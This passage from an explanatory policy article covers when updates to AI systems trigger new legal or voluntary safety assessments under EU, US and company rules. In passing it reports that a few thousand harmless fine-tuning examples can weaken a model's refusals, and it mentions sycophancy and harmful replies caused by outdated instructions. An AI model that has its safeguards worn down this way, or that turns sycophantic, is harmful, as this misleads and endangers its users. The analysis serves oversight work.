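The details could change each answer. CERRE treats routine retraining on the latest year of applications as a borderline case, even though retraining may shift the system's accuracy for some groups. It also doesn't settle how to treat changes that staff make to the scoring through the vendor's settings. Memory can automatically change how the system does its job, so a vendor could argue that those changes fall under the exception for learning if the first assessment covered them.

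A new purpose is easier to judge. If the shop starts using the system to decide which employees to promote, CERRE considers this a distinct high-risk use. It is less clear whether extending the system from sales jobs to every job in the company is a distinct use, because the purpose is still recruitment.

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that if the vendor tests an update on some applicants to compare results, regulators could see this as either research on a new version or the release of a modified system.

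### When a customer becomes the provider

If the shop, and not the vendor, makes the substantial modification, the shop has to carry out the new assessment. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a customer takes on a provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
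- It changes the purpose of another AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

So the shop could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights or code, just by writing a prompt that makes its ordinary assistant rank job applicants and using it for that. Putting the shop's name on the assistant would not have this effect if the assistant only answered questions about benches.

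The original provider must then help the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A shop that ignored such a restriction could take on all of a provider's duties without much of the information it needed to meet them.

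CERRE finds that the Act doesn't directly require customers to tell the original provider about a modification, and a company that sells access to thousands of customers can't easily monitor what each one builds. It is also unclear how much use for a high-risk purpose is enough. CERRE considers an employer's position uncertain if its HR staff use a general chatbot to summarise CVs but rank the applicants themselves. An agent might also compare applicants as one step of a larger task that nobody described as recruitment. The Commission's draft guidelines address this by extending the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*.

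A general-purpose assistant also lacks a baseline for identifying a substantial modification. The term is defined by comparison with the version of a system that its provider assessed for a stated purpose, and a general-purpose assistant has usually had no such assessment.

### One third of the original computing

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and limit serious risks. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after a customer fine-tunes such a model.

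Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The customer's duties as provider then cover only the modification.

The garden shop's fine-tuning would fall far below this threshold. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each token of fine-tuning takes about as much computing as a token of the original training. The shop would then reach the threshold at 5 trillion tokens. If it fine-tunes the model on 10,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them five times, it uses 50 million tokens, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

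The threshold is easy to apply, and it spares small companies from paperwork meant for AI developers. But it is based on how much computing a change uses, not on how the change affects the system's behavior. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a few thousand harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. New instructions, tools and memories use no training compute, so they can never reach the threshold.

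### Products that learn after they are sold

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for injuries and some other damage caused by defective products, including defective software, but it doesn't require them to repeat any tests. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law.

Suppose a robot lawnmower learns the layout of its owner's garden and, after a year, has learned to cut so close to obstacles that it injures a child. Under the directive, a court deciding whether the mower is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

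Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something still under the manufacturer's control, such as a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. So a test that found no defect before the sale would not protect the mower's manufacturer if a later update had caused the injury.

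If another company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others, that company takes on the manufacturer's liability. A substantial modification, which may come from a software update or continuous learning, can also restart the ten-year limit on claims.

The directive is less clear about chatbots. It covers software but not information as such, so courts may disagree about whether an assistant that gives dangerous advice is a defective product. It also applies only after somebody has been hurt, although the prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to retest their systems.

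### Approving changes in advance for US medical devices

In the United States, makers of medical devices can have future changes approved before they make them. A law of December 2022 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI divides the plan into three parts:

- **The changes.** The maker lists each planned modification, such as retraining on new data or supporting another scanner.
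- **The method.** The maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the performance the new version must reach.
- **The effects.** The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release the listed updates without a new application, as long as it follows the approved method and the new version passes the tests. A change that isn't in the plan is subject to the usual rules, which may require a new application.

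An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software gives medical staff instructions for moving the probe as they take ultrasound pictures of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, included a plan for future modifications. In a study of the software, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and experts judged nearly 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber.

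Such a plan suits this software because the software has one task and experts can judge whether a picture is good enough. The maker can run the old and new versions on new scans and compare the results with a limit the FDA has already accepted. This solves a problem with vague triggers, because the maker and the FDA agree before the change on what counts as a pass.

The garden shop could write a similar plan for some of its updates. It might commit to retraining the assistant each month on new chats, testing every version with 3,000 fresh requests, and releasing only versions that give at most eight harmful replies. If it let staff change only five features, as in the earlier example, it could also test all 32 set-ups in advance and allow the ones that pass.

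It could not write a useful plan for free-text instructions or for whatever customers might tell the assistant to remember, because nobody can list these changes in advance. An open-ended assistant also has no single measure of success, so it could stay within a limit on harmful refund promises while getting worse at handling medical emergencies. A plan can still require tests after such a change, but it can't establish beforehand that the change is acceptable.

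### What the AI developers have promised

Leading AI developers publish policies on when they will test their models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Two sets of public rules deal with much the same subject. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

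| Policy or rule | Changes that count | Does a customer's own set-up count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025 version) | Four times the effective computing of the last model assessed, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | New frontier models; much more capable agents; updates with unexpectedly large gains; major changes in how OpenAI offers a model | Not by itself |
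| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable | Possibly, if the developer learns of it |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version | The law doesn't address this |

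In Anthropic's policy, "effective computing" means the amount of computing adjusted for better training methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice as much computing. Companies revise these policies often. In the first version of its policy, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase in effective computing and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the 2025 version replaced these numbers with a judgement about capabilities. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 put more weight on regular risk reports, which the company planned to publish every three to six months.

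OpenAI's framework covers more than changes to the weights. When OpenAI first lets customers fine-tune a model, or adds a significant feature, it has to reconsider its reports on the model's abilities and safeguards if they no longer reasonably apply. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to test the result when the garden shop fine-tunes its own copy.

The Code of Practice covers the widest range of changes. Under the Code, developers should update their risk report to the EU's AI Office when further training, new tools or more computing power during use materially changes what a model can do. They may also have to update it after a material change in how people use the model or in the systems other companies build with it, after a serious incident, or after new evidence that the old tests were unreliable. For their most capable models, developers generally have to update the report at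 least every six months.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a substantially modified frontier model, and the largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. But each of these large developers decides how much modification is substantial, and explains the decision in its published framework. Outsiders can therefore criticise a threshold that is too high, but two companies could make the same change and only one of them report it.

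All five also focus on severe risks, so an update that made an assistant more sycophantic, or less careful with someone who has an eating disorder, might not require a new assessment under any of them.

### How broad should the trigger be?

CERRE argues for a high threshold. AI companies update their products constantly, and if every improvement could require new compliance work, some companies would delay improvements, including ones that make a system safer. Several CERRE members that would benefit from a high threshold, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the study appeared, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its conclusions. Regardless of these members' interests, the practical problem is real. If each version of Cursor's coding model needed a two-week assessment, and only one version could be assessed at a time,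 Cursor could release 26 versions a year instead of about 1,750.

Abraham and Bucknall are more concerned about changes that the rules don't cover, because the rules use vague terms and mostly apply to the model itself. A rule limited to the model would not have covered the outdated instructions behind Grok's antisemitic replies.

The two sides' positions overlap. CERRE wants regulators to consider changes to system prompts, tools, filters and human oversight as well as to the model. It is concerned with how large a change must be before it leads to a full assessment. Abraham and Bucknall would also reserve the full evaluation for large changes in behaviour, and require only disclosure for many smaller ones.

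A company could address both concerns by running the short, fixed set of tests described earlier after every change, and repeating the full assessment only when the results or the system's purpose changed enough. Someone would still have to decide how much change is enough for each kind of system.

CERRE suggests that regulators consider a periodic check of whether small updates have together become a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' costs. The right interval depends on how fast the system changes. An annual check might suit hiring software that is updated four times a year, but for a product that changes every few hours, a limit on the total change since the last full assessment would work better than a fixed schedule.
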